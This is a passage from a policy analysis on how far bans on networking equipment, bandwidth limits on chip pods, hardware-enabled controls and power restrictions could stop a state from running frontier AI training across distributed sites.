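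*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained frontier models across buildings on more than 100,000 chips since Llama 4. Meta nests the kinds of parallelism in the usual way, with data parallelism between buildings, and only 11.3% of the traffic crosses from one building to another. Meta plans to use sites more than 200 km apart because no single place can supply enough power, and has tested its methods on spools holding up to 500 km of fibre.

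Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because they did not want the network to complicate the work of the people who tune and debug the model. That is a sensible choice for a company that can buy fibre, so the frontier companies' preference for ordinary training is not good evidence that low-communication methods fail at large scale.

Smaller firms can buy such links too. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes how the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centres with 83 km of dark fibre, which a customer leases without equipment and fits with its own. The link carries 136,000 Gbps, fast enough that DeepSeek-V3's whole gradient would cross in less than a tenth of a second. *Scale-across AI*, from the equipment supplier DriveNets, presents the two sites as one logical cluster. WEKA and DriveNets helped build the system and are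 advertising it, but the distance and the delay of 0.9 milliseconds are consistent with the speed of light in fibre.

A run by a company called Core Automation falls between these extremes. The only source for it here is a news aggregator's account from November 2026, so it deserves less weight than the runs above. The company reportedly trained a model of about 32 billion weights on two clusters some 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link. Sending one 16-bit update at that speed would take about 20 seconds. Doing so at every step would leave the chips waiting much of the time, but the delay would hardly matter if the clusters synchronised every few dozen steps.

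The reported test of DiLoCoX, a method that researchers at China Mobile helped to develop, used a model with 107 billion weights and a 1 Gbps link. 0G, the company that promotes the method, acknowledges that software simulated the link. The test shows that the method runs on a very large model, but it does not show what training Chinese companies have done across their own data centres.

### The distance to the frontier

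In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less compute than was used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Since 2020, the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

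The first trend did not continue through 2026. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by now, but Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³, which is within the range Epoch AI had already recorded. If frontier runs grew fivefold over the year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold. Each record depends on a single project, so one large run could change this quickly, but an enforcer should not assume steady growth of 20-fold a year.

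Epoch AI also overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It put the speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes in the Covenant-72B paper imply about a tenth of that speed, so the true gap is more than 3,000-fold. The lower figure is also consistent with Epoch AI's own estimate of how far such networks could grow.

An open project that used a single cluster in 2026 helps explain the gap. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a conventional run by a team that had grown to ten full-time staff. The model has 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion for each token, and the team planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems and needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which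 is almost six times as much as Covenant-72B, on about five times as many chips.

The two runs had similar speeds per chip, about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Marin and 5 × 10¹⁴ for Covenant-72B. Mixture-of-experts models like Marin's are harder to run efficiently, so the comparison favors Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet. Even so, the similar speeds suggest that Covenant-72B was small mainly because it had only about 160 chips. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft train on a network design that can connect well over 100,000 chips, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026).

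### How many chips volunteers could gather

Epoch AI doubts that projects that train models over the internet will reach the frontier this decade, because it thinks they will struggle to get enough chips. It considers such training technically feasible at frontier scale and does not see bandwidth as the obstacle. About 15.7 million H100-equivalents existed at the time, and the largest data centre held under 2% of them. Many of the rest must be idle at times, but their owners would have little reason to lend them.

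Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to judge how many chips a project might attract. One is Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. It reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network that sustained this for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training needed. The comparison is generous because each Folding@home computer could work on its own piece of the problem, while a training run needs participants with enough memory for at least part of a large model.

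Bitcoin gives a higher ceiling because it pays people to take part. Its equipment was worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site that draws about a gigawatt and can carry out a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison is about how much money a network can attract. Covenant AI also paid people to take part, and the total value of its network's token briefly passed $1.5 billion, according to BlockEden.xyz. That is far below Bitcoin's scale, and a token's price is a poor guide to how much hardware its holders will buy.

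Epoch AI concluded from these two cases that internet networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The range is wide because growth depends on how many people will join and what they will be paid.

### Why a state is different

A state that owns its chips does not have to recruit anyone, and it can choose machines of one type, reserve links between them and keep every site running throughout a run. The table shows what different stocks of chips could do in 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. The last column allows for a 1.25-fold loss, which Charles and colleagues' measurements imply for eight replicas of a model with 2.4 billion weights.

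| Chips, in H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Local-equivalent compute on eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

A state with the smallest of these stocks could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a month. With 10,000 chips, it could pass Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and with 100,000 it could reach four times the estimate for GPT-5. The chips would have to work and be free from other uses, and the state would need engineers who could keep such a run going.

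Hiding the run in hundreds of small sites would waste much more compute. If 10,000 chips at 625 sites had the 6.6-fold loss that Rahman's simulator gives, 100 days of training would amount to about 5 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, before any penalty for a badly sized model. That is still ten times the total for Covenant-72B and five times the treaty's limit. An enforcer judging what a haven could train should therefore start from the number of chips the haven holds, not from the size of the runs that volunteers have managed.

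## Judging what a ban on networking equipment would still prevent

A ban on networking equipment leaves a haven with all its chips but limits how many of them can work as one machine. When training a model of 100 billion weights, a haven with 10,000 H100s and nothing faster than 10 Gbps switches would probably get between a quarter and two-fifths of the useful compute it could get with proper AI networking. That is still several times the draft treaty's limit. The ban's effect depends on which links it covers, because links inside a server, between servers and between sites carry very different amounts of data.

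### How many chips have to sit together

A replica needs enough chips to hold the model and the optimiser's data. In ordinary training with AdamW, each weight takes 16 bytes of memory: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. How To Scale Your Model estimates ten bytes because it leaves out the gradient and the precise copy.

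At 16 bytes per weight, a model of 100 billion weights takes 1.6 terabytes, which fills 20 chips of 80 gigabytes each. The chips also need room for intermediate results, and they usually come in servers of eight, so the realistic minimum is 24 chips in three servers. The table gives the bare minimum for other models.

| Model | Memory needed | Chips with 80 GB (H100) | Chips with 180 GB (B200) |
|---|---|---|---|
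| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion weights | 0.16 TB | 2 | 1 |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | 1.15 TB | 15 | 7 |
| Example, 100 billion | 1.6 TB | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 135 | 60 |

Covenant-72B shows that a developer can train a model of 72 billion weights without any pod network. A single server of eight B200s has enough memory for a whole replica, so the run needed no connection between servers except the internet. A haven with chips of that generation could train any model of up to about 80 billion weights this way.

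Twenty chips is also not a hard minimum for the 100-billion-weight model. A developer can store the running averages in fewer bits or move them to the server's ordinary memory, with some loss of speed. The developer can also split the model between sites, as in the Agora run, but this costs more.

### What each layer of links must carry

Suppose the 100-billion-weight model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, and the 24 H100s run at 40% of their rated speed. The replica then processes about 15,800 tokens per second. Engineers would normally use tensor parallelism among the eight chips in each server, pipeline parallelism between the three servers and DiLoCo between replicas. The last row of the table assumes 100,000 tokens per step, H = 100 and 4-bit updates.

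| Links | Traffic | Average speed needed in each direction | Would ordinary equipment do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | Tensor parallelism | 480 Gbps per chip | No |
| Between servers in a pod | Pipeline parallelism | 2.6 Gbps | Yes, a 10 Gbps Ethernet switch |
| Between sites | DiLoCo updates | 0.6 Gbps | Yes, a leased telecom line |

**Inside a server**, low-communication training doesn't change the networking that chips need. The chips mostly have to wait while they exchange data, so the links must be several times faster than the average in the table. An H100's links carry about 3,600 Gbps in each direction, far more than any ordinary network equipment, and at that speed exchanging data takes about 13% of the training time.

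The traffic between servers depends on what the pod is for. Joining three servers to run one copy of the model takes only 2.6 Gbps, because each server passes on one set of intermediate results per token. A larger pod usually needs much more bandwidth because it holds several copies and averages their gradients at every step. With ten copies on 240 chips and a million tokens per step, each server would need to send about 150 Gbps. Two or three 100 Gbps Ethernet ports per server could carry that, and ordinary data centres use such ports for many purposes.

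Mixture-of-experts models depend more on a fast pod network. Their experts are usually spread over many servers, and each token's intermediate results travel to several of those servers in one layer after another. A ban on fast switches and network cards would therefore hinder a haven training a model like DeepSeek-V3 more than one training a model that uses all its weights for every token.

Ordinary telecom equipment is enough to link sites, as Douillard noted of Google DeepMind's run across four US regions. A coalition would have to cut off supplies for a haven's whole telephone and internet network to deny it such links. Even then, the haven would keep the equipment it had already installed. Chinese companies are among the largest makers of both switches and optical parts, so a ban on either would achieve little unless China enforced it.

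### What the ban would cost a haven

A ban on pod networks mainly reduces a haven's effective compute. With smaller pods, the haven needs more replicas to use all its chips, and it loses more compute when it averages them. The next table applies this to 10,000 H100s training the 100-billion-weight model for 100 days.

| Best equipment available between servers | Chips per pod | Pods | Compute lost | Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
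|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI networking | 1,250 | 8 | 1.25-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| A few 100 Gbps ports per server | 240 | 42 | 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold | 1.2–1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 Gbps switches | 24 | 417 | 3.2-fold to 5.2-fold | 0.7–1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The loss for eight pods comes from measurements by Charles and colleagues on smaller models. In the other two rows, the lower loss follows Epoch AI's rule and the higher loss follows the rate implied by Rahman's simulator. Both are extrapolations, so the actual loss could fall outside these ranges.

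Even in the last row, the haven would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at least sixfold. The ban would matter more to a haven with only 1,000 chips. If the ban limited it to 24-chip pods, it would need about 42 pods and would get 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, just over the limit. It could do more computation by training for longer, but that would give the coalition more time to find the run and respond.

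### The US limit on link speed

The United States has tried to control AI training through link speed before, but it restricted chips rather than network switches. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) puts the link-speed threshold at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The rule applied only to chips that also reached a certain computing speed, which eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* puts at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

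Because the rule required both, a chipmaker could escape it by lowering either one, and Nvidia lowered the link speed. Its A800, made for Chinese customers, had 400 GB/s links, compared with 600 on the A100. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reports that Nvidia cut the link speed by about half, to around 300 GB/s. Those figures conflict, because half of the H100's 900 GB/s is 450. Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences, but both 300 and 450 GB/s are below the threshold.

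In the 100-billion-weight example, halving the link speed would double the time spent on exchanges inside a server, but this would add only about 13% to the training time if the engineers changed nothing else.

DeepSeek's engineers changed how they trained DeepSeek-V3, which ran on 2,048 H800s. According to the company's technical report, they avoided tensor parallelism altogether, divided the model into pipeline stages, and spread its experts over several servers. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, according to the report, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft treaty's limit.

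The DeepSeek case is good evidence that a moderate limit on links inside the server does not prevent a large training run. We can't use it to judge a ban on switches and network cards, because DeepSeek trained on one cluster with a fast network between its servers and did not need DiLoCo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter for identifying restricted chips. In the full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the parameter, but the new thresholds do not include link speed.

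Under the 2023 thresholds, a chip needs a licence if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more, which equals 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This is the old limit on computing speed, but it now applies however slow the chip's links are. The Bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training. The Bureau also added a test of performance density so that buyers could not combine a larger number of smaller chips instead. TechPowerUp listed the A800 and H800 among the chips the new rule covered.

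### What the rules say about networking equipment

The chip rules did not extend to switches. When a commenter asked about router and switch parts that met the chip thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not meant the controls to cover telecom equipment. It would not classify a router or switch as a computer, although a separate category for equipment with encryption could include some.

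An older and broader entry does cover networking equipment. As set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it applies to equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 80 megabytes per second, or 0.64 Gbps. That threshold is low enough to include almost any useful link between sites. But the entry falls under anti-terrorism controls, not the regional-stability controls that the Bureau used for China. It also exempts passive equipment, "network access controllers" and connections inside a computer, including the links inside a server that low-communication training still needs.

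The rules can also restrict a switch because of its intended use. A separate control applies to goods destined for a supercomputer in a restricted country, and one commenter complained that it could stop even a standard laptop. The 2023 document defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision or 200 petaflops of single-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) About 1,500 to 3,000 H100s would provide that much computing power, depending on which of the chip's double-precision speeds is used.

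The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not meet the definition of a supercomputer. A haven that divided 10,000 H100s equally among eight distant sites would have 1,250 at each, too few to meet it. The control still has some value against a single large cluster, its original target.

### Dropping networking limits or moving them into the server

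Low-communication training has led some writers to give up on networking limits and others to propose applying them elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the sceptical case. It considers capping link speeds or the number of chips that can communicate during a run. Regulators could impose these caps externally, with slow cables or physical separation between pods, or build them into the chip. External measures would be quicker to introduce but would depend on continued inspection, while chip-level ones would probably take years to develop.

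The paper objects to both mainly because Google DeepMind trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A developer could also divide one run into parts that each stay within the limit. The paper concludes that the long-term usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable" and recommends them only alongside measures that track or cap total compute.

Ansari reports a more sweeping objection by Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The objection is serious for any attempt to police networks everywhere, but it is weaker against a coalition that controls the supply of AI chips and uses networking limits only to reduce what a haven can do with those chips.

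DeepMind's result also concerns the traffic between replicas. It gives strong reason to expect little from a ban on links between sites, but it does not show that the chips inside a replica can work with slower connections. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that export controls could focus on networking equipment inside servers and on the bandwidth and latency of the chips' memory. They expect this to give more precise control over large-scale training, but leave open whether researchers will find ways to reduce communication in tensor and pipeline parallelism as DiLoCo does between replicas.

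Links inside the server are the hardest to replace, but controlling them is difficult in practice because they are built into the chip, and the switches that join them usually sit on the same board. A coalition therefore cannot withhold them from a haven that already has complete servers. It can refuse to supply spare parts or require slower links in the chips it still exports, but refusing to sell those chips would be more effective than slowing their links.

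The other drawback is that a developer can do without tensor parallelism, as DeepSeek did. If each of the 24 chips in the example became its own pipeline stage, the links between them would need only about 2.6 Gbps. Every chip needs a far faster connection than that just to exchange data with its own server. The price is idle time. With p stages and m mini-batches per step, a simple pipeline stands idle for

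(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

of the time. For mini-batches of 4,096 tokens, this is about 9% if the replica processes a million tokens per step and 49% if it processes 100,000. Slow links inside the server would therefore hurt most when the haven has to use hundreds of small replicas, each with a small share of the text. They would do little to a few large pods.

Tensor parallelism becomes much harder to avoid when a single layer does not fit on one chip. At 16 bytes per weight, an 80-gigabyte chip can hold a layer of up to 5 billion weights. In models that use all their weights for every token, layers reach that size when the whole model has roughly half a trillion weights. A strict limit on links inside the server would therefore mainly constrain very large models of this type.

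Ansari found no quantitative analysis of how low such a limit would have to be to block frontier training while allowing other high-performance computing, and rates limits built into the chip as speculative. The 100-billion-weight example suggests that the 2022 threshold was far too high. Links would have to be limited to about 100 GB/s, a sixth of the threshold, to double the training time with tensor parallelism, and a developer could then switch to a pipeline. Inspectors can check some limits, such as the 128-chip groups with very little outside bandwidth proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), but they would need physical access, which a haven would refuse.

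Restricting links between sites has therefore lost nearly all its value against a haven. Restricting fast switches and network cards for pods still has some value, because without them the haven must use more replicas and may lose more than half of its useful compute. Links inside the server matter most to training, but the coalition's main chance to withhold them is before it sells the chips.

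## Setting bandwidth limits that block training but allow inference

A coalition could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data instead of withholding equipment, if inspectors can check the limit. A haven might accept this in a settlement that let it keep its chips, or the coalition might build the limit into chips it exports. The chips would remain useful for inference (running a finished model, for example to answer questions). One proposal would limit each pod of 128 chips to a 1 Mbps connection. With the methods used in the largest internet run so far, training a model of 405 billion weights across 128 such pods would need a connection about 480 times faster. However, the limit does not stop a run that fits inside one pod, and it is much less effective against training that consists mostly of generating answers.

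### Fast links inside the pod, slow links out of it

Under the proposal Scher and Thiergart describe, chips in the same pod would keep their usual links of 400 Gbps or more. All traffic in and out of the pod would pass through special equipment with a physical switch that sets the connection to slow or fast. The slow setting can easily carry text but not the updates that training requires.

Inspectors would visit at random times, and cameras would monitor the cables and the position of each switch. The inspectors would not need to see the code, weights or data, which a government would be least willing to show them. But they would have to rule out hidden connections, since even a 5G phone can carry about 500 Mbps, enough for a pod to join a distributed run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

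The slow setting also makes it hard to load a model. At 1 Mbps, loading a model with 405 billion weights would take about 75 days. The proposal therefore allows the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could have the equipment ready in under two years, mostly by adapting existing products. The limit would be as easy to remove as to install. A haven could expel the inspectors and reconnect its pods, which would warn the coalition but leave the haven with working chips.

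### The calculation for a model of 405 billion weights

The example uses Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each pod must send and receive a gradient of about 810 GB at every step. A step took 6.2 seconds, so the traffic is 131 GB/s in each direction.

Ordinary training uses about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Meta's figures imply that 128 chips can read about 40,000 tokens per second during inference. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each one can be identified with 17 bits, and reading needs 85 KB/s. Generating text is slower and needs only 17 KB/s.

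To allow for low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart then assumed that pods could synchronise 100 times less often and compress each update 100-fold, which reduces the training traffic to 13.1 MB/s. They chose a limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mbps) to slow even this run about 100-fold while leaving room for inference.

| Activity | Traffic per pod in one direction | Compared with the 1 Mbps limit |
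|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 17 KB/s | 0.14 times |
| Reading text | 85 KB/s | 0.7 times |
| Training with two 100-fold savings | 13.1 MB/s | 105 times |
| Training with the savings achieved in Covenant-72B | 60 MB/s | 480 times |
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 1 million times |

The inference figures are rough because they come from scaling up a test on 16 chips, and a larger pod may process more text per chip. Text also compresses well, which would leave room for a stricter limit.

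Images and video are a harder problem. A one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to leave a pod, blocking the pod's other output during that time. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the rest more closely. The limit could also be looser for incoming data, so models could still read images but not produce them.

### How much margin is left in 2026

The fourth row of the table uses Lidin and colleagues' settings for Covenant-72B, with 30 inner steps and updates 73 times smaller than 16-bit ones. Together these reduce traffic about 2,200-fold. To allow for better methods, Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold reduction, which is still more than a large run has achieved.

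At 1 Mbps, one of these compressed updates would take about 25 hours to leave the pod. If the chips kept training in the meantime, they would take about 14,300 inner steps between synchronisations, roughly seven times the highest number researchers have tested. A run that combined the most inner steps from one experiment with the strongest compression from another would still need 2.8 Mbps, and no experiment has shown that a model still learns well with both.

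These figures assume that 128 pods share each step, as in Meta's run. The margin is smaller for a haven with fewer pods. If eight pods divided the same batch, each would process 16 times as much text, so a step would take about 99 seconds and the pods would exchange updates less often. Each pod would need 30 Mbps with Covenant's settings, and only 6.6 Mbps with two 100-fold savings. The untested combination of extreme settings would fit under the bandwidth limit. Eight pods contain only 1,024 H100s, but they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four weeks.

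The periods of fast connection are a more immediate weakness. At 400 Gbps, a pod could send a complete, uncompressed update for this model in about 16 seconds, so pods could synchronise every 48 hours without using the slow connection. They would take nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges with 128 pods, or about 1,740 with eight. The lower figure is within the range that researchers have tested, though on much smaller models and with far less text between exchanges. The coalition could prevent this by allowing fast traffic only into the pod, which is enough to load a model, but pods that train together must also send their updates out.

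A separate limit on outgoing data would help during normal operation too. Generating text needs 17 KB/s (136 kilobits per second), so an outgoing limit of about 150 kilobits per second would still allow inference but make synchronising almost seven times slower.

Limits on a pod's outside connections do not affect a training run that stays inside the pod. At the speed Meta achieved, 128 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 225 days. The same number of B200s would take about 100 days. A pod of 128 H100s is eight times the size at which the draft treaty requires registration. Smaller pods would take longer to reach the FLOP limit but would make inference on large models less efficient. The coalition should therefore set pod size by total computing speed as well as by the number of chips. Inspectors would also need some other way to check what a pod does over many months.

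### Splitting the model between pods

A haven could also give each pod a different part of one model and pass activations between pods. Activations are much smaller than gradients. At Llama's width of 16,384 values, each token's activations take about 262,000 bits, roughly 15,000 times as much as the token itself. The bandwidth gap between training and inference is therefore about a hundredth of the gap in ordinary data-parallel training. Taking more inner steps does not reduce this traffic.

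Scher and Thiergart tested the limit against a model designed to suit this arrangement. It has 128 stages, one per pod, and a width of only 5,000. At 16 bits per value, each token takes 80,000 bits, so a connection of 1 Mbps carries

1,000,000 ÷ 80,000 = 12.5 tokens per second.

If the pods compressed the activations 100-fold, they could process 1,250 tokens per second. Ramasinghe and colleagues have since reported compressing activations this much without losing quality, though only for models of up to 8 billion weights. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times as many as the pods could. In 100 days, the pods would process only 11 billion tokens, far too few to train a model the size of Meta's well.

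The limit therefore holds against this method too, but it may need revising. Scher and Thiergart point out that new model designs could make activations easier to compress, and that activations grow more slowly than the rest of a model as it gets larger.

### Building the limit into the chips

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made a related proposal that would not depend on inspectors staying in the building. In their "fixed set", a manufacturer would authorise a group of chips to communicate quickly only with one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible design in which a secure hardware component would verify the connections. The chips would stop working if they detected altered software or an unauthorised chip in the group. They could still communicate with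 anything outside the group, but only very slowly.

The same paper describes an adjustable version. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them, and communicates with no more than a set number of them. Only a regulator or another trusted body can raise that number. This would suit an agreement that relaxed the limits in stages, but attackers could also target the mechanism for changing the limit.

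Replacing broken parts is awkward if the set of chips in a pod is fixed. Rahman cites Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. Not every failure requires a new chip, but the regulator would need a secure way to admit replacements without letting the owner enlarge the pod.

An owner might also tamper with the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the owner might need to compromise only a few, which could then carry averaged gradients between pods. Data could also leave through a server's ordinary processor instead of the chips' own links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to that route, but this would do little against low-communication training, which exchanges data too rarely for short delays to matter. The limit has to apply to the amount of data on every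 route out of the pod.

Rahman expects the fixed set to block the traffic DiLoCo needs, while O'Gara and colleagues worry that better decentralised training could defeat it. Either could be right, depending on how much outside traffic the chips allow. A limit of 1 Gbps would stop ordinary training of a large model but is more than enough for the Covenant settings, even in the 405-billion-weight example, while a limit of 1 Mbps would stop both kinds of training.

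Timing is the larger obstacle. Rahman notes that manufacturers cannot add the fixed set to most existing chips, so it would not cover the chips a haven already has. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. H100s already have counters that record how much data crosses their links, but Nvidia designed these for finding faults, and an owner with access to the chip's built-in software could probably falsify the readings.

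The coalition could encourage manufacturers to start sooner. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US government define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported hardware with those features from new restrictions. US rules already require companies seeking case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China to state the chips' interconnect bandwidth, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). This disclosure does not stop the buyer from joining chips together.

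### Why a cap on internet speeds would not work

In theory, bandwidth limits can also make training expensive outside an inspected building. Rahman estimated the cheapest hardware that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute at different connection speeds if every site stayed below 16 H100-equivalents.

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 16 | $12.9 million |
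| 300 Mbps | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

As bandwidth falls, the cost rises slowly at first, then jumps almost 24-fold between 30 and 10 Mbps. At 10 Mbps, Rahman's cheapest design splits each copy of the model between two sites, and the chips spend most of their time waiting. If the run took the full two years or so that Rahman allows, each site would do about a hundredth as much work as a site with 100 Mbps. Part of the extra money pays for a better model, since this run trains one closer to the right size for its compute.

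A national cap would therefore have to be around 10 Mbps to be a serious obstacle, at least for sites this small. Average download speeds in the United States and China are more than 20 times higher, so the cap would cut off most of what people now use the internet for. Exempting some customers would defeat the purpose, because each site holds chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its owner could easily pay for a better connection. A regulator could not inspect every broadband customer, and the sites might be in residential areas. Rahman rates caps as highly effective against private groups and weak against states, calls the burden on everyone else "extreme" and recommends against using caps. A government that hosts banned training would have no reason to impose a cap on itself, and it could use its own fibre anyway.

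An inspected building avoids these problems because the limit applies only to known AI chips and a few cables that inspectors can see. The limit can also be much stricter. One Mbps shared by 128 H100s is about 80 times less bandwidth per chip than 10 Mbps shared by 16. Text inference works under such a limit, so the owner loses little permitted use, whereas a household would lose nearly all its internet use. The method still depends on the haven declaring its chips, since inspectors cannot limit the connections of pods they do not know about.

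### Training that consists mostly of generating answers

The main threat to these limits is a change in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating answers, and a pod doing this looks like any other pod doing inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating synthetic training text could come to take up most of the computing used in training, in which case their limit might barely slow training. At the speeds in their example, 128 pods could generate nearly 9 trillion tokens in 100 days and send them out without exceeding the limit. A developer could then use that text to train a model at another site.

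The developer still needs somewhere to update the weights. If the limit prevents pods from sharing that work, one pod has to do all of it while the others generate answers. Let g be the share of the run's total chip time that goes into generation. The largest run that one training pod can support then uses

1 ÷ (1 − g) pods.

INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computing for generation as for training. At that ratio, one training pod could support a run of 5.5 pods, or about 700 chips. If generation took 99% of the computing, one training pod could support a run of 100 pods, or 12,800 chips. Generation's share at leading developers is unclear, so an enforcer cannot yet tell how much of their training the limit would stop.

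Generating pods also need new weights as the model improves. At 1 Mbps, the 62 gigabytes that INTELLECT-2 sent out in each round would take nearly six days to reach a pod. But Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights stored for generation stay exactly the same after each step. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by tiny amounts, and the copies used for generation store each weight in a 16-bit format that registers only changes of roughly one part in 256 or more. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, where small changes add up until they are large enough to register in the 16-bit format.

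Sending only the changed values reduced an update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines could rebuild the new weights exactly. The next table shows how long sending such an update would take at 1 Mbps. The last two rows assume that the same 100-fold saving applies to larger models, which Miahi and Belilovsky did not test.

| Weights in the model | Full copy | Changed values only |
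|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31 hours | 19 minutes |
| 32 billion | 6 days | 1.4 hours |
| 405 billion | 75 days | 18 hours |

The limit would still slow such a run. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a 7-billion-weight model updated every 50 seconds needs about 200 Mbps to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. But generating pods can keep working with slightly old weights, and updating them less often reduces the total data sent. More than 98% of the values stayed the same over as many as eight steps, so one update covering all eight would be about twice the size of an update for a single step.

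Sharing the weight updates among several pods remains much harder. Miahi and Belilovsky also compressed the traffic between trainers, but for the 7-billion-weight model each trainer still had to send 1.77 gigabytes every eight steps. Sending that much at 1 Mbps would take about four hours, while the computing in their example takes less than a minute. The limit therefore allows most of the generation but still restricts the part of reinforcement learning that changes the model.

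A coalition could tighten the rules by letting pods load new weights only every few weeks. Inspectors would then have to examine the data coming in over the slow connection to make sure it did not contain weights disguised as text. But a haven may have accepted the bandwidth limit because it kept that data private.

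## Judging what power restrictions would still prevent

A coalition can limit the electricity a haven supplies to any one place, refuse to sell the heavy equipment that such a supply needs, or restrict the country's total electricity. Splitting a run across sites helps a haven cope with the first two restrictions, because each site needs less power. But it usually raises the total electricity needed, because the haven must run more chips, or run them for longer, to make up for lost efficiency. A limit of 100 megawatts per campus would hardly affect a haven with fewer than about 70,000 H100s, whether or not it splits its runs. It would affect frontier-scale runs, but a haven could get around it by splitting them across about ten sites.

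### Local limits and national limits

A local limit works because a large power supply needs a substation and lines that can carry it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more took over 55 months to process. The country's highest-capacity lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

A developer can avoid the grid by generating power on site. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts, and the developers of the largest intend to build their own off-grid supply. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, or about $2,000 per kilowatt. The coalition would therefore have to restrict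 turbines and large generators as well as transformers. It might also have to restrict gas, since Epoch AI notes that a gigawatt of off-grid power would need something like a large new pipeline.

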